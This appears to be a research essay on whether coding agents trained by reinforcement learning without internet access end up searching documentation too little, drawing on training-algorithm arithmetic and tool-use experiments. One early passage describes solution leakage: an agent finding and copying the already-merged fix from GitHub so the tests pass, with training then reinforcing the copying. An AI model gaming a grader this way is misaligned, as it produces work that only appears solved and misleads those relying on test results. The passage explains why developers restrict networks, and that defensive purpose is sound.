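# Whether coding agents trained without internet access search and read documentation too little in use

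## What offline training leaves out of an engineer's work

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop, running commands, reading the output, editing files and running tests until it submits a change or reaches a limit. Developers teach models much of this skill by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training makes its more successful behaviour more likely. The machine it practises on often has no internet connection, whereas a human engineer doing the same job would have a browser open. Agents trained this way may therefore search the web and read documentation too little when they work on real projects.

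A coding agent consists of a model and a surrounding program called the harness, which supplies the prompt and the tools the model may call, and sets limits such as a maximum number of steps. If the harness offers no web search tool, the model cannot call one, however good it might be at searching.

### How an agent learns from repository tasks

*SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a convenient example because it describes a complete training procedure for a coding agent. In each task, the agent receives the text of an issue (a bug report or feature request) for an open-source Python project and a container, an isolated Linux system that holds the project's code as it stood before the repair. Its three basic tools are a shell for running commands, a file editor, and a command to submit. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. When the rollout ends, the grader applies the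 agent's patch to the original code and runs a set of tests, which the agent usually does not get to see. Some of these tests fail on the original code and should pass after a correct repair. The rest already passed and are used to check that the patch has not broken anything else.

If $U$ is the set of tests and $\hat p$ the agent's patch, the reward $R(\hat p)$ is 1 when every test in $U$ passes on the patched code and 0 otherwise. The learning algorithm raises the probability of the actions in rollouts that scored 1 relative to those in rollouts that scored 0. The environment consists of the task, the machine, its files, its network rules and the grader.

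$R$ does not depend on how the agent arrived at its patch. An agent scores 1 whether it read the documentation, guessed correctly or copied the answer. Copying is possible because many of these tasks come from public projects where the problem was fixed long ago. The reference fix is on GitHub in a merged pull request (a proposed change that the maintainers accepted). With an open connection, the agent can search for the wording of the issue, find the pull request and download the patch. It can also install a later release of the same project and read the repaired file. Either way the tests pass, and training then strengthens copying. This problem, called solution leakage, is the main reason developers give for restricting the network. The version history on the local disk may also contain the fix, so Song and colleagues disable the commands `git log` and `git show`. Chen, Meng and colleagues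 (2026), in *BeyondSWE*, a benchmark of 500 tasks, delete all history later than the task's starting point.

### A dependency that changed

Suppose an online shop's code calls a payments library. After the model's training data ends, the library's maintainers release version 5, which replaces `charge()` with `create_payment()` and expects amounts in cents instead of euros. Someone at the shop upgrades the library, the tests fail, and an agent has to fix them.

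The missing function is easy to notice because Python stops with an error. The changed unit produces no error, so code that passes 20 for a twenty-euro order still runs, and the customer pays twenty cents. If the library only forwards the number to the payment company's server, an engineer can't tell the unit from the library's source code, but the migration guide on the company's website explains the change in one line.

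The shop is invented, but the situation is ordinary. *Generative Compilation* (2026) started with the 100 most downloaded Rust packages that had a minor or major version change in the preceding six months, kept those whose public interface had changed, and built 30 test projects that need the new calls. Chen and colleagues collected 178 real migrations from 120 Python repositories. In these tasks, the container already holds the upgraded dependency, but the project's code still expects the old one. In one task, the agent has to adapt a Stanford project to version 1.0 of OpenAI's Python library, which had changed how callers specify a model on Microsoft's Azure service. Current models have probably seen that change in their training data, whereas the payments example assumes a change they have not seen.

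Models do badly on such changes when they work from memory. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tested recall of widely used Python libraries version by version. For most models, accuracy on interfaces that had changed fell with newer versions, while accuracy on stable interfaces stayed nearly flat. Including the version number in the prompt did not measurably help. The models often used a familiar call that still ran under the new version, so no error message would have revealed the mistake. An agent with a shell can do better by inspecting the machine, but it first has to identify which calls might have changed, and a single file may contain hundreds of them.

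### What engineers look up, and what a sealed machine keeps

*Mapping the Information Journey* (2023), a study of software developers in China, reports that senior developers find information through sources including official sites, source code, search engines, developer communities and GitHub projects. They also post questions on GitHub and question-and-answer sites.

The best evidence here on upgrades comes from *How Do Developers Use Migration Guides?* by Monno, Shimari and colleagues (2026). They checked 101 Java libraries known to have made breaking changes. Of these, 93 publish release notes, only 28 publish a separate migration guide, and 8 publish neither. They also found 64 pull requests that link to the migration guide for Log4j, a logging library whose second version broke a great deal of existing code. Of the 40 they read closely, 17 did not update Log4j at all, so engineers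 also use the guide outside the upgrade itself. The count leaves out engineers who read the guide but never mentioned it. Monno and colleagues also cite earlier work in which library users turned to question-and-answer sites for difficult breaking changes, especially where the official documentation fell short.

A lookup here means consulting information outside both the model's memory and the project's own source code. Some lookups need no network, because an installed dependency includes some of that information.

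| Source | What it could supply in the payments example | On a sealed machine |
|---|---|---|
| API reference | The arguments of `create_payment()` and the unit of the amount | In part: comments and type declarations in the installed package |
| Migration guide | The replacement for each old call | Usually missing |
| Changelog or release notes | A list of what version 5 changed | Present if the package includes the file |
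| Issue threads and Q&A sites | Reports from other shops that hit the same problem | Missing |
| Upstream source code | The exact behaviour of the library | Present for most Python packages; later fixes and the company's server code are missing |

An agent working offline mostly has a record of what the code does. The reasons for a change, and the problems other people had with it, are mostly recorded elsewhere. The agent can learn some of what is missing by experiment, such as calling a function to see what it returns, but it can't test a call to an outside system such as a payment company's server.

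Maintainers can make more documentation available to agents offline. In March 2026, Next.js (2026), a framework for building websites, began including its full documentation as text files in the installed package, in the version that matches the code. According to the Next.js guide for coding agents, the pages that explain individual error messages are not included, so an agent has to fetch those over the network.

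### Three meanings of "no internet"

People use "no internet" for at least three different arrangements, and an agent's chances of finding the migration guide differ in each.

In one offline setup, the harness offers no search tool, but the machine may still be online. Song and colleagues gave their agent no web search tool but kept network access so that it could install packages, so a shell command could in principle fetch a web page. Chen and colleagues isolate the effect of the tools by comparing a version of their agent that has a shell, an editor and a command to finish with one that also has a search tool and a browser tool.

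In some offline training setups, network calls fail, so a command that tries to download a page or a package returns an error. The agent may still have a search tool, because the search can run on the model company's servers and return results to the agent even though the agent's own machine has no internet access.

The remaining arrangement is filtered access, where a filter determines which requests succeed. Chen and colleagues block addresses and commands that lead to the target repository, on GitHub, GitLab and elsewhere, and leave the rest of the web open, so an agent could still read the payments library's documentation. A filter that allows only a short list of package registries also prevents most copying, but it blocks most documentation.

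Strictly speaking, offline training means reinforcement learning in environments where the agent cannot reach the internet by any of these routes. The SWE-Master set-up is not offline in this sense, although its agent, like one in a fully sealed environment, had no search tool. Claims about the effects of "training without internet" are hard to assess without knowing which set-up the developer used.

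### Deployed agents differ too

The products people use are just as varied, according to their makers' documentation in 2026. Some give agents internet access. Mistral's *Sandbox environment* describes a cloud machine with outbound access that lets the agent install dependencies, fetch documentation and call outside services. According to Cursor's *Security & Network*, cloud agents have internet access by default, and customers can restrict it to a list of domains.

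Other sandboxes start without external network access. The one described in Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* can reach only the domains the customer names, and its built-in tools are a shell and a file tool.

By default, the commands that OpenAI's Codex runs have no network access, but its web search tool is on. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the tool draws on an index of web results that OpenAI maintains, and that users can switch it to live pages or turn it off. *Indexed Web Search* (2026) describes a further mode, added in June 2026, that sends live queries but opens only pages that the server approves. So an agent whose commands cannot reach any website may still find the migration guide, if the index has a recent enough copy.

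Products that filter an agent's internet access tend to allow package downloads more readily than documentation sites. GitHub's Copilot agent works behind a firewall whose recommended list of allowed sites covers package registries, container registries, certificate authorities and browser downloads, but has no category for documentation. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot's pull request includes a warning with the address and the command, which is a useful record of attempted lookups. In the cloud version of Codex, setup scripts have full internet access, and the agent then works offline by default. Customers who turn on internet access for the agent can choose a preset list of domains, given in OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. The list includes github.com, the Python package registry and the Go package documentation site, but neither Read the Docs, which hosts the manuals of many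 Python projects, nor Stack Overflow.

Anthropic's filter is finer. New cloud environments for its agent, Claude Code, start with access to package registries and other approved domains. Requests to GitHub's API fail for any repository the user has not attached to the session, even a public one, but individual files from public repositories remain available through a different address. In the payments example, Claude Code could therefore read a migration guide that the maintainers keep as a file in their repository, but could not fetch the library's issue threads through the API.

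GitHub says it sets these limits because code or secrets could leak out, and OpenAI also cites prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions contained in a web page. These stated reasons have little to do with copied fixes. How the underlying model was trained can't be inferred from these settings, but they do affect how records of real sessions should be interpreted, since a firewall may have blocked an agent that never opened a documentation page.

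### When too little is too little

Underuse means failing to make a lookup that would have improved the expected result by more than it cost. Let $p_0$ be the probability that the agent's change is correct without the lookup and $p_1$ the probability with it. Let $v$ be the value of a correct change and $c$ the cost of looking, in time, computation and exposure to misleading or hostile text. Skipping the lookup is underuse when

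$$(p_1 - p_0)\,v > c.$$

Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of getting the payment unit right from memory and a 95% chance after reading the guide. If a mistake takes the shop four hours to correct and the guide takes a minute to read, that minute of reading saves an average of 108 minutes of corrections. For a call to Python's built-in sorting function, the chance of being right from memory, $p_0$, is already close to 1, so a minute spent reading the documentation would be wasted. A low number of lookups therefore doesn't prove that an agent looks things up too little.

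Reading documentation also doesn't always improve the agent's odds of success. The page may describe another version, or the agent may read about the new function and still write the old one. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) tests for the second problem by describing the changed interface in the prompt and measuring how often the generated code attempts to use it at all. Chen and colleagues' search prompt instructs the agent to search only when the repository lacks the information, to read the page itself and not just the search snippet, and to check the installed version before using a pattern found online.

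The worry about offline training then comes down to three questions:

- **Does offline training lower the rate of lookups?** This is a question of cause. The direct test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, one with a network and one without, and compare how often each looks things up in later use. No such experiment appears to have been published, so the evidence is indirect.
- **Is the resulting rate too low?** An agent might consult documentation half as often as a human engineer and lose nothing, if it remembers more interfaces or reads installed source code faster. The comparison that counts is with the lookups that would have paid for themselves.
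- **Does that cost anything?** Underuse implies some expected loss by definition, but the loss could be trivial, or it could fall mainly on cases like the changed payment unit. Test scores may not settle the matter, since a shop whose tests never check the amount charged would accept the faulty patch.

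## How offline training could weaken the habit of looking things up

Under the suspected mechanism, a model starts reinforcement learning with some tendency to look things up, because people do so throughout the text it learned from. Without internet access, a lookup can't help and may waste time, so rollouts without one do at least as well. Training favours the actions in those rollouts, so lookups become rarer, or at least don't become more common. When the finished agent later gets internet access, it keeps the habits it learned offline.

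This is a hypothesis. The early steps follow from the arithmetic of the training algorithm, given some assumptions about the environment. The last step is a guess about how the model generalises, and it is the most doubtful, because a model could instead learn that downloads fail on machines without internet access and behave differently elsewhere.

### How the algorithm assigns credit

Many developers train agents with group-relative policy optimisation, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. For each task, the current model produces a group of $n$ rollouts. Let $m$ be the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ their standard deviation. A rollout that earns reward $r_i$ then has the advantage

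$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}.$$

A positive advantage makes the actions in a rollout more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. In the basic version, everything the model wrote during a rollout gets the same advantage, because the algorithm does not identify which action caused the result. A download command in a failed rollout is therefore penalized as much as the faulty edit. Text returned by a tool is left out of the update. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends updating the model on the tool calls it chose and masking out the results.

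Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a routine repair on a machine without internet access. Four pass the tests and get a reward of 1. Two get 0 because the agent tries to download a documentation page and the command hangs until time runs out. The last two get 0 because of ordinary coding mistakes. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure has −1. The two attempts with a download therefore average −1, while the other six average $(4-2)/6 = +1/3$. The update makes the agent less likely to fetch documentation, although nobody set out to discourage it.

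Training doesn't discourage requests if a failed one leaves the agent's chance of passing unchanged. Suppose the machine refuses the request at once and the agent carries on as if it had never asked. One of the two rollouts with a request now passes, as do three of the six without. Both sets pass half the time, so the average advantage in each is zero, and the update neither encourages nor discourages requests. The pass rates can differ by chance in a single group, so the overall effect depends on the average over many groups.

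A short formula covers both cases for a simplified agent that makes one yes-or-no decision per task about whether to attempt a lookup. Let $f$ be the probability that it does, and let $d$ be its success rate with a lookup minus its success rate without one, both measured in the training environment. Apart from a scaling factor, the average push on the log-odds of a lookup is

$$f(1-f)\,d.$$

*From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the same difference $d$ for models that can call image-analysis tools. When only the final answer earns reward, the expected gain from a call is the change in the probability of being correct. In the payments example, this change is $p_1 - p_0$. With the network off, the migration guide cannot raise $p_1$, so $d$ is about zero at best.

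### Lookups that never happen in training

The factor $f(1-f)$ is tiny when $f$ is, so training barely changes a behaviour that the model rarely tries. If an agent attempts a lookup in 1% of rollouts, about 92% of groups of eight rollouts contain no attempts. If the harness has no search tool and the agent never tries to fetch a page through the shell, training has no direct effect on lookups. The agent's tendency to look things up stays roughly where earlier training left it, whereas an agent with network access might have learned when reading documentation helps.

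That missed lesson could be a strong one. *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that when $k$ of $n$ rollouts succeed, each success gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(n-k)/k}$ and each failure gets $-\sqrt{k/(n-k)}$. If the payments task were run eight times on an open network, and only the one rollout that read the migration guide passed, that rollout would get +2.65 and the others −0.38 each. With the network off, all eight fail, so their rewards are identical, every advantage is zero, and the group contributes nothing. Offline, the tasks that depend most on documentation therefore neither encourage nor discourage an agent from looking for it.

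Developers often remove such tasks anyway. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, drops coding tasks that the current model solves reliably or never solves, which leaves about 4,000. The Qwen team at Alibaba also filters by pass rate, according to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026). If a developer measures pass rates on a machine without internet access, this filter keeps only tasks that the model can sometimes solve offline.

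Cui and colleagues treat the choice of training tasks as the central problem. They argue that rewarding correct answers alone reinforces useful tool calls only if training includes failures that a call can repair. To test for this, they resume a model's attempt from the same point several times, with and without a tool's output, and call the question repairable if the output raises the success rate by at least 50 percentage points. Repairable questions made up half of their reinforcement learning data. A model in a sealed environment can't read web pages, so the share of questions it could repair by reading one is zero. However, their evidence comes from questions about images, and the right share for coding is unknown.

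Even training with internet access may not teach agents to look things up enough. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that web research agents trained by reinforcement learning often stopped after too few searches and ran new searches far more often than they opened pages. The paper attributes this to weak starting models, whose own rollouts rarely contain better behaviour to learn from. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection, an AI company, had a similar problem when it wanted its Beam model to admit ignorance. The starting model rarely declined to answer, and reinforcement learning can only reinforce behaviour that is already present, so Reflection first fine-tuned the model on examples, two thirds of which were refusals to guess.

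Turn limits and length penalties make this worse. An agent that is new to searching will waste some searches before it finds a useful one, and tight constraints on turns or length leave less room for those failures.

### Lookups that fail and lower the reward

The closest documented cases of a model abandoning a tool after early failures involve images. In *Pixel Reasoner* (2025), Su, Wang and colleagues taught a model to zoom into pictures and select video frames. At first it used these operations badly, so using them drew more negative feedback than plain reasoning did, and many training questions didn't require them. Under standard reinforcement learning the model used them less and less, which Su and colleagues call a learning trap. In *DeepEyesV2* (2025), the code a model first wrote to analyse images often failed to run, and the model gradually stopped writing code and answered directly.

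Those failures were partly the model's own fault, and practice could have cured them. But a download from a sealed machine fails however well the agent writes the command. Whether the failed attempt is penalized depends heavily on the details of the environment, and it isn't necessarily.

Some developers limit how much a refused request disrupts the agent's work. The network filter in *Avalon-M1* (2026) immediately returns an error with the reason for the refusal, so that tools do not hang. The Qwen team's filter also reports to the agent what it has blocked. A refused request uses up one turn, and the average rollout in the Qwen team's training grew from 50 turns to 130, so losing one turn would rarely cause an agent to fail a task by reaching a turn limit.

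A command that hangs until the whole rollout times out is more serious, and its effect depends on how the developer scores the timeout. Pu and colleagues count timeouts that the agent caused as failures and discard rollouts spoiled by a server fault. In their software-repair training, a timeout earns −0.2, which is worse than a wrong patch. Zeng, Li and colleagues handle rollouts that exceed a turn or token limit differently: they keep them in the group's mean and standard deviation but do not update the model on them. *Rufus-Air* removes rollouts that ended through infrastructure trouble, such as a dropped connection, before it computes any advantages. Applied to the two hanging downloads in the example, these rules give quite different results:

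| Treatment of the two timed-out rollouts | Their advantage | Average advantage of the other six |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0 | −1 | +0.33 |
| Reward of −0.2 | −1.17 | +0.39 |
| Kept in the group statistics, left out of the update | None applied | +0.33 |
| Removed before the statistics | None | 0 |

The pressure against lookups disappears completely only if the two rollouts with a lookup are removed from the statistics. If they stay in, the six without one still score above average, and the model still shifts towards them.

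Developers have good reason to remove infrastructure faults from training. *iCoder-27B* (2026) describes a training run in which the model was learning from infrastructure failures as if they were its own mistakes. But a blocked download might not be removed. The sealed machine is working as intended and the agent issued the command, so an automatic rule would probably classify the failure as the agent's mistake. Developers also disagree about how to handle timeouts. Song and colleagues excluded cut-off rollouts from the update, as an earlier project had recommended, and their training collapsed.

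A penalty for length or for each call lowers the reward even when a lookup is refused instantly. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and deducted 0.05 per tool call from correct answers only. Under that rule, a first call has to raise the chance of a correct answer by up to 2.5 percentage points to offset the deduction. A web lookup from a machine without internet access doesn't raise that chance, so each attempt would slightly lower the expected reward.

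Selecting tasks that the agent can solve offline also strengthens this effect, because a failed lookup gets a negative advantage only if other rollouts in its group succeed, and the selection makes such groups common. But the pressure against lookups weakens as they become rare. At $f = 1\%$ it is about a nineteenth as strong as at 25%, so penalties alone are more likely to make lookups rare than to eliminate them.

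### When working locally always succeeds

An agent could also lose the habit even if it never tried a lookup that failed. Without internet access, every successful rollout consists of local work, such as recalling an interface, searching the installed packages or running a small experiment. Training reinforces these behaviors, so the agent could come to prefer local work in general, and keep preferring it when a web search would find better information.

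Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning narrows behaviour beyond the tasks that earned the reward. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that as a model's answers to questions it can solve become less varied, so do its answers to questions it can't. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), a model trained on puzzles produced longer chains of calculating and checking, but fewer steps that abandon a failing approach. The coding equivalent would be an agent that keeps rereading a library's source code when it should look for the migration guide. Both results concern reasoning in text, so they make it plausible that offline training weakens the habit of looking things up, but they don't test it.

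After Reflection trained Beam on customer-service tasks, some of which required asking the user follow-up questions, the model also asked unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations, and Reflection had to add penalties to stop it. But when the Qwen team trained models on recorded rollouts from one harness, the gains carried over poorly to other harnesses. A preference for local work might likewise not carry over to a product with a different prompt and different tools.

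Some developers try to prevent that kind of narrowness. *K2-Horizon* (2026) varies the system prompt, tool names and result formats during tool-use training so that the model does not depend on one harness. Doing the same with offline coding tasks could help useful skills generalise, but it could equally spread an unwanted preference for working locally.

Selecting tasks that can be solved offline matters most, because local work is then enough for every task the agent sees in training. Turn limits and length penalties could push the agent further, towards answering from memory. Reading an installed changelog uses up a turn that answering from memory would save, so a tight turn limit might even reduce the use of documentation that is already on the machine.

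### What works against the loss

Reinforcement learning has no built-in bias against tools. Zeng, You and colleagues trained models on mathematics with a Python interpreter that always worked, rewarding only the final answer and imposing no penalty for tool calls. The 7-billion-parameter model's tool use rose from 2.2 rounds of calls per problem to 6.8, more than they estimated the problems required. If a call helps even slightly and carries no penalty, $d$ is positive and training keeps increasing tool use. They caution that an interpreter may not represent search engines. Still, the result suggests that an agent trained on an open network could search too much, which would make it a poor standard for how much searching is enough.

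Habits from pretraining can also survive later training, because many recipes penalise drifting away from a reference model, often the one that training started from. When Pu and colleagues removed that penalty, a measure of the variety in their agent's actions ended at 0.038 instead of 0.217. Their software-repair run used a penalty weight a hundred times larger than the one in that experiment. A penalty that strong should help to preserve rare behaviours, including lookups. However, *Rufus-Air* set the penalty to zero for most of its training on contest-style programming problems.

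A model trained to code offline usually gets other training too, some of it with a search tool. *K2-Horizon* trains a separate search expert that can run queries and open pages. *Rufus-Air* teaches general tool use, which it calls a "transferable habit", before its coding and search stages. That first stage raised scores on two tool-use benchmarks by 7.8 and 9.8 points. Qwen3-Coder-Next combines experts in web development, user experience, question answering and software engineering, but no separate search expert.

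It is less clear whether practice on search questions helps an agent that is repairing code. A model could learn to search when someone asks it a factual question and to work locally when it sees a repository. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found that agents can learn to choose tools based on superficial cues in the prompt, though the effect largely disappeared when the correlation between cue and task fell below about 80%. If none of a model's coding environments have internet access, seeing a repository correlates perfectly with the web being of no use.

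A deployed agent's prompt also encourages searching just by describing a search tool. Language models readily use whatever tools they are offered. On a benchmark where none of the available tools was relevant, Zeng, You and colleagues found that leading models still called one about 20% of the time, and open-source models 37.5% of the time. Reinforcement learning may weaken this tendency, however. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) reports that models became less sensitive to the mere presence of a tool description as training went on, which reduced both the benefits and the harms of including one.

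A user can also tell the agent to check the documentation. Coding training doesn't seem to harm instruction following much. During *Rufus-Air*'s coding-agent stage, the score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions such as formatting rules, fell from 96.2 to 95.7. The agent would probably obey an instruction to read the migration guide, though a formatting test is weak evidence for that.

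### Willingness and skill

An agent can get the payment unit wrong because it lacks willingness, meaning the tendency to start a lookup when it would help, and so never looks for the guide. It can also look things up and still get the unit wrong because it lacks skill. For example, it might search for "payment error", open a blog post about version 4 and write the amount in euros. A more skilled agent would have put the library and function in the query, preferred the maintainers' guide to a blog post, and checked that the page matched the installed version.

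An agent with poor search skills gains little from a lookup, because its $p_1$ is hardly higher than its $p_0$. If the gain doesn't justify the time the lookup takes, the agent is right not to search, and this shouldn't count as underuse.

Training without internet access could affect an agent's willingness to search differently from its skill at searching. Penalties for failed downloads and a preference for local work mainly reduce willingness. A lack of practice affects skill as well, since an agent that never sees a page of search results can't learn which ones to trust. But skills don't necessarily decay when training leaves them out. The *DeepSeekMath* model improved on problems solved with tools even though its reinforcement learning used only written reasoning. It is more likely that the agent's searching fails to improve while the rest of its work does.

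Studies of other tools show that models often fail to call a tool and often answer wrongly even after calling it. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* examined 370 image questions that a model got wrong both with and without access to a zoom tool. When it had access, the model never called the tool on 271 of these questions and called it on the other 99.

*AgentRobustBench* (2026) tested agents on temporary tool errors, where the right response was to make another call. An agent trained on tools that never failed got 808 cases wrong. In 380 of these it made no further call, often telling the user to try again later, and in almost all the rest it made a wrong call. Training with simulated faults made the agent more likely to try again but no better at making the right call. Failures fell to 702, and the share of failures with no further call fell from 47.0% to 34.2%,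 or about 240 cases, but the number of wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462.

### What to expect when search is switched on

The three explanations make different predictions about how an agent trained offline will behave when it gets a working search tool. Testing them requires comparing the agent with the same model before its coding training and with a copy trained with network access. Without the earlier version, nobody can tell whether the agent lost the habit of searching or never had it. Explicitly telling the agent to search helps separate willingness from skill. If it then finds and applies the right information as well as the copy trained with network access, its skill is intact.

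| Explanation | Lookup rate compared with the model before coding training | Evidence that would single it out |
|---|---|---|
| Lookups never happened in training | About the same, but below the copy trained with a network | Attempts were rare from the start, and searches are clumsy even under instruction |
| Failed lookups lowered the reward | Lower, mainly for the kinds of request that failed | Attempts fell during training, and fell less where refusals were instant and free |
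| Local work became a general preference | Lower, even for tools that never failed | The rate fell although training contained almost no failed lookups, and the agent spends longer in installed source code |

If the model has only learned to recognise machines without internet access, its lookup rate should recover once the prompt mentions a working connection or a first request succeeds. If it still avoids searching after several searches have returned useful results, that would be much stronger evidence of a lasting habit.

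## Experiments that withhold a tool in training and then offer it

Nobody appears to have published a direct test on coding agents. The closest substitute is an experiment with a much simpler tool, a function that enlarges part of an image.

### A zoom tool, present or absent in training

*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* compares two models that can read images, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. Only Qwen3-VL had been trained with a zoom tool before its release. The researchers trained both models by reinforcement learning on about 15,000 questions about images, rewarding only correct final answers. At regular intervals they tested each model on six benchmarks, with and without the tool. The difference in accuracy is the effect of the tool.

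That effect has several parts. Offering a tool can change an answer even if the model never calls it, because the prompt now contains a description of the tool, known as its schema. The researchers therefore sort the questions whose outcome changes into four groups:

| Outcome without the tool → with the tool on offer | Model calls the tool | Model doesn't call it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | Call gain | Schema gain |
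| Right → wrong | Call harm | Schema harm |

With each group measured as a share of all questions, the effect of the tool is the two gains minus the two harms. Each share is also a product of three factors. If $F$ is the set of questions the model gets wrong without the tool, $c$ means that it makes a call and $\checkmark$ that its answer is right, then

$$\text{call gain} = P(F)\;P(c \mid F)\;P(\checkmark \mid c, F).$$

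The researchers call these factors mass, policy and quality. For a coding agent, mass would be the share of tasks it gets wrong offline, policy would be how often it opens the documentation on those tasks, and quality would be how often it then succeeds. Policy and quality correspond roughly to willingness and skill.

Suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks offline, looks something up in a quarter of those, and succeeds 80% of the time when it does. Its call gain is 8 percentage points. If training halves the failures and changes nothing else, the call gain falls to 4 points, even though the agent is as willing to look things up as before. Qwen3-VL's failure rate without the tool fell from 47% to 31% during training. That drop alone would have cut its call gain by about a third. A fall in useful lookups is therefore weak evidence that an agent has lost the habit of looking things up, unless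 someone also checks how many tasks still need a lookup.

When the tool was available throughout training, the models mainly learned to avoid errors caused by using it. Offering the tool lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by 6.4 points at the start of training and raised it by 2.0 points at the end. On questions the model could answer unaided, the share of calls that led to a wrong answer fell from 39.8% to 4.4%. On questions it could not answer unaided, the share of calls that led to a right answer rose only from 9.7% to 13.2%, a rise within the margin of error.

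Even after training with the tool, Qwen2.5-VL did not use it often enough. Two of the researchers examined 100 of the persistent failures in which the trained model had made no call, and judged that it should have called the tool in 82 of them. In the 99 failures that did include a call, the model enlarged the wrong region in 52 and misused a good enlargement in 37, and the target was still hard to make out in the other 10. So if a coding agent trained offline misses useful lookups, that alone doesn't show that the lack of network access in training is the cause.

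The most relevant comparison is in an appendix to the study. The researchers trained each model three ways on the same training budget: without the tool, with it, and with it plus a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used it. They then offered the tool to all the resulting models.

The kind of training made a large difference for Qwen2.5-VL. After training without the tool, it almost stopped calling it, whether or not it could answer the question unaided, so its call gain and call harm were both close to zero. The version trained with the tool kept a meaningful call gain while its harms shrank. The bonus led to more calls, which increased both call gain and call harm. For Qwen3-VL, all three kinds of training gave similar results, with call gain and call harm both declining gradually. The study plots these results as curves and gives no figures for the gaps.

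In tests without the tool, the models trained without it had final scores within one percentage point of those trained with it. A developer who ran only those tests could not have known from the results that Qwen2.5-VL had stopped using the tool.

The natural reading of "no tool access" is that Qwen2.5-VL's training prompts did not mention the tool. If so, the model had few or no failed calls to learn from, yet it still stopped calling the tool. That fits a general preference for working unaided better than it fits a penalty on failed lookups. The training also included no penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so nothing discouraged the model from losing behaviours it did not use. Song and colleagues left out the same penalty when they trained their coding agent.

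Before this training began, the researchers also described the tool to the models but forbade them to run it. Accuracy fell by 5.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL and by 13.0 for Qwen3-VL, the model that knew the tool. A coding agent is in a similar situation when it trains without internet access but its prompt still describes a search tool. If the description distracts the agent as much as it distracted these models, training would reward the agent for ignoring the description.

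### When tool use survives reinforcement learning

The contrast between the two models suggests that a tool habit survives if the model is already good at using the tool. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *PRIOR*. They gave Qwen2.5-VL a zoom tool and a tool for running Python code. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned three copies of the model, each on a different set of 2,000 worked examples, 1,500 of which used a tool. Those 1,500 examples each contained one tool call in the first set, two or three in the second, and four or more in the third. All three then went through identical reinforcement learning, with both tools working and a reward only for correct answers.

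| Calls per tool-using example | Questions on which the model used a tool, before → after reinforcement learning | Effect of offering the tools on accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| One | 67.7% → 75.0% | −0.3 → 0.0 points |
| Two or three | 58.5% → 20.8% | −14.7 → −2.9 points |
| Four or more | 50.6% → 5.4% | −20.1 → −2.7 points |

With the tools available, all three copies finished with an accuracy between 66% and 68%, but one used a tool on three quarters of the questions and another on one in twenty.

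Hu and colleagues explain the divergence with a simplified model of training. Let $I$ be the share of attempts that use a tool, $C$ the success rate of those attempts and $D$ the success rate of the rest. The overall success rate is then $A = IC + (1-I)D$. Suppose that training changes the probability of each attempt in proportion to its reward minus this average. The tool-using attempts together then grow at the rate $I(C - A)$, and substituting for $A$ gives

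$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I(1-I)(C-D).$$

Tool use therefore grows only while attempts with a tool succeed more often than attempts without one. The simpler one-decision formula given earlier predicts the same direction of change but a different speed. In that formula, the log-odds change more slowly as lookups become rare. Here they change at the steady rate $C - D$, so the probability of a lookup that lowers the agent's reward would keep declining towards zero. Both formulas are idealisations, and a real training run can't penalise a lookup that never appears in its samples.

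Reinforcement learning made one copy almost stop using its tools, which was reasonable because offering them lowered its accuracy by 2.7 points. But better fine-tuning examples could have made the tools useful. Hu and colleagues kept only 320 of the third set of examples, mostly those in which the model reasoned longest before each call, and repeated them so that the total amount of fine-tuning stayed about the same. After the same reinforcement learning, offering the tools raised accuracy by 1.2 points, while accuracy without tools barely differed (68.6% against 68.9%).

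However, some of that 1.2-point gain didn't come from using the tools. On ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts, the better-taught model called a tool on 0.6% of questions, yet offering the tools raised its accuracy by 1.0 point. At least 0.4 points of that must have come from questions on which it made no call, which is the schema gain described above. A similar test of documentation search should therefore record lookups as well as the difference in scores.

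By the same rule, a model should use a reliably helpful tool more and more, as happened with the Python interpreter that Zeng, You and colleagues provided. In their later tests, the extra calls went mostly to harder problems. On easy school mathematics, the trained model made 2.2 calls per problem, up from 1.5 before training. On the 2025 problems from AIME, a hard American school competition, it made 8.6, up from 1.5. Further training with a small penalty per call cut the average across three benchmarks from 5.1 calls to 1.7 and lowered accuracy by only about one point.

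Zeng, You and colleagues did not train a copy without the interpreter, so their experiment can't show the effect of withholding it. An agent trained online may search too much, so a comparison with an offline agent has to measure how much the extra searches help.

### Question answering with and without search

Looking up documentation is more like searching an encyclopedia than enlarging a picture. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained to answer factual questions using a search engine over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia with models trained to answer them without one. Averaged over the benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with search answered 39.4% of questions exactly right, and the one trained without it answered 27.6%. The 7-billion-parameter search model was one that another team had released, so that pair is not perfectly matched. Lin and colleagues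 trained both versions of a 3-billion-parameter model themselves and found a similar gap, 38.1% against 23.1%.

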